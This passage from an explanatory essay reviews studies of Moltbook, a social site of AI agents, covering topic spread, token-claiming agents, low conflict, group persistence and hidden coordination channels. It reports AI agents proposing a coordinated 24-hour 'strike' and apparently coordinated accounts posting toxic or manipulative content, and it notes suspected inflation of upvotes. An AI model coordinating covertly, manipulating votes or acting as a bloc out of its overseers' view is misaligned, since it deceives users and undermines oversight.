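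The threshold of 2.0 may be too low for that description. If the team measured entropy in bits, as is common, four equally frequent topics are enough to reach it. Still, the most common topic in a typical submolt covered only 23 per cent of its posts, and m/travel had no posts about travel.

Feng and colleagues found more order in the form of posts. They grouped similar posts in 189 larger submolts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 of the submolts, at least one group did. The two results are compatible because a submolt can have a standard way of writing posts and still cover many subjects.

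It is less clear whether agents settled in particular submolts. Feng and colleagues report that 85.6 per cent of agents used only one, but many agents posted only once and could not have used more. Ayan looked at 18,300 agents with at least five posts, leaving out the cryptocurrency transactions. About a third concentrated on one or two submolts, while nearly half posted widely. Those that stayed in a single submolt were most often in m/general, the default.

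#### Taking sides

The sharpest division on Moltbook was between agents that claimed cryptocurrency tokens and agents that wrote ordinary posts. Ayan found 109,959 agents that posted only token transactions, 56,417 that posted only ordinary text and 6,362 that did both. Some agents that wrote ordinary posts objected to those that claimed tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the transactions in submolts meant for other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. The complaints appeared in 51 submolts, 30 of which had received no such transactions.

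The token agents had hardly any contact with anyone, including each other, so they were not really one side of a divide. Only 8.2 per cent of their transaction posts received a comment. Many agents also changed what they posted. Among those that made both transaction and ordinary posts and were active for at least a week, 59.1 per cent moved toward ordinary posts over time.

Astral Codex Ten describes another possible division, between agents that founded religions and agents that dismissed religion and philosophy as a waste of time. One of the critics, coalition\_node\_039, has a name from the numbered set of accounts that Zhang and colleagues think one owner probably ran, so a reader could easily mistake one operator's accounts for a movement.

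Open disagreement would be good evidence of opposing camps, and *Form Without Function* reports almost none. A model trained to recognise arguments classified 34.18 per cent of the relations between messages as support and only 0.01 per cent as conflict. The conflict figure is probably too low, because the model learned from human debates and may miss the way agents disagree. The same paper labels 3.1 per cent of posts and comments as harassment, insults or other toxic language, and De Marzo and Garcia found words of disagreement in the comments on about a third of the posts they checked.

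Other measures still point to little conflict. Ting and colleagues rated 318 of 5,839 comments (5.4 per cent) as negative. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges, although a hostile comment early in a thread made later ones more likely.

### Groups that outlast their members

Most agents soon left Moltbook, but a faction can survive even if all its original members leave. In 2007 Gergely Palla, Albert-László Barabási and Tamás Vicsek tracked groups using the phone calls of more than four million people and the joint papers of more than 30,000 scientists. They found that large groups lasted longest when their members kept changing, while small groups lasted longest when membership stayed almost the same.

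To follow a group through such changes, they divided the number of members it had at both of two times by the number it had at either. Suppose a group of 20 replaces two members every week. Over two consecutive weeks, 18 members belong in both and 22 belong in at least one, so the overlap is 18/22, or 82 per cent. After ten weeks the group may have none of its original members, even though it never changed abruptly.

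A large faction on Moltbook could therefore have survived the high dropout rate if it had replaced its members gradually. Gradual replacement requires a steady supply of recruits, which the site seems to have lacked after its first weeks, and some way for recruits to learn who belongs. Copying could help them pick up a group's language from its old threads, but most agents saw mainly new posts. The dropout rate is a more serious obstacle for a small faction, which depends on keeping its members.

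None of the Moltbook studies has followed communities in this way. Li, Li and Zhou's daily networks would allow it, but only for 12 days.

The closest thing to a plan for lasting joint action in Alexander's account is a strike set for 1 March. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents switch to open-source models for 24 hours, and two others, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join. Alexander doubted that the agents could organise anything a month ahead, because the models could complete tasks of about four hours only half the time. He thought Moltbook's agents were much better at starting projects than at continuing them.

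### Contact outside the public replies

All these tests could miss a faction whose members keep in touch by other means. Zachary counted a tie between two club members when they regularly met outside the club's classes and meetings. If he had recorded only who trained together, he might not have been able to predict the split. Studies of Moltbook's replies have a similar limit, because agents can also be connected through private messages, follows, votes or a shared operator.

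Private messages are the most serious gap in the evidence, since they allow the repeated, two-way contact that public threads lack. *Form Without Function* covers only public posts and comments, but the one detailed case of lasting influence, between AI-Noon and eudaemon\_0, apparently involved private messages.

Follows could show which agents wanted to keep reading each other, but Holtz could not obtain the list of who followed whom. Follows from before 25 February might have been especially informative, because until then Moltbook instructed agents to be very selective about following. Researchers would still need to check a complete list against other behaviour, because on Chirper, whom agents followed had little to do with whose posts they commented on.

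Votes could hold a group together without any replies. Its members might upvote each other's posts every day, but this would look like ordinary popularity because vote totals do not show who cast the votes. The totals can also be false. An agent called Shellraiser received 316,416 upvotes in the first days, which Alexander says is more than the number of agents on the site. He suspects its operator found a way to generate them.

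Shared operators are harder to rule out than the Passau team suggests. The team found almost no X accounts linked to more than one agent. Yet of the ten agent accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content in its data, five have very similar records. Each produced between 13,300 and 16,400 such items, which made up 63.5 to 65.4 per cent of its output, and received between 11,200 and 13,400 upvotes. Between 23 and 25 per cent of each account's comments matched the topic of the post. Five independently run agents would be unlikely to match this closely, so one operator may have run them all.

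Accounts run by one operator are not a faction of agents. But operators who know each other could direct their agents as a bloc, and the agents could stay together without memory or replies.

A hidden faction that tried to influence the rest of the site would probably leave some public traces. Its members might comment on the same posts or promote the same accounts, and their timing could expose them, as it did for the four accounts in the February comment flood. Researchers would have to look for small sets of accounts that keep appearing together.
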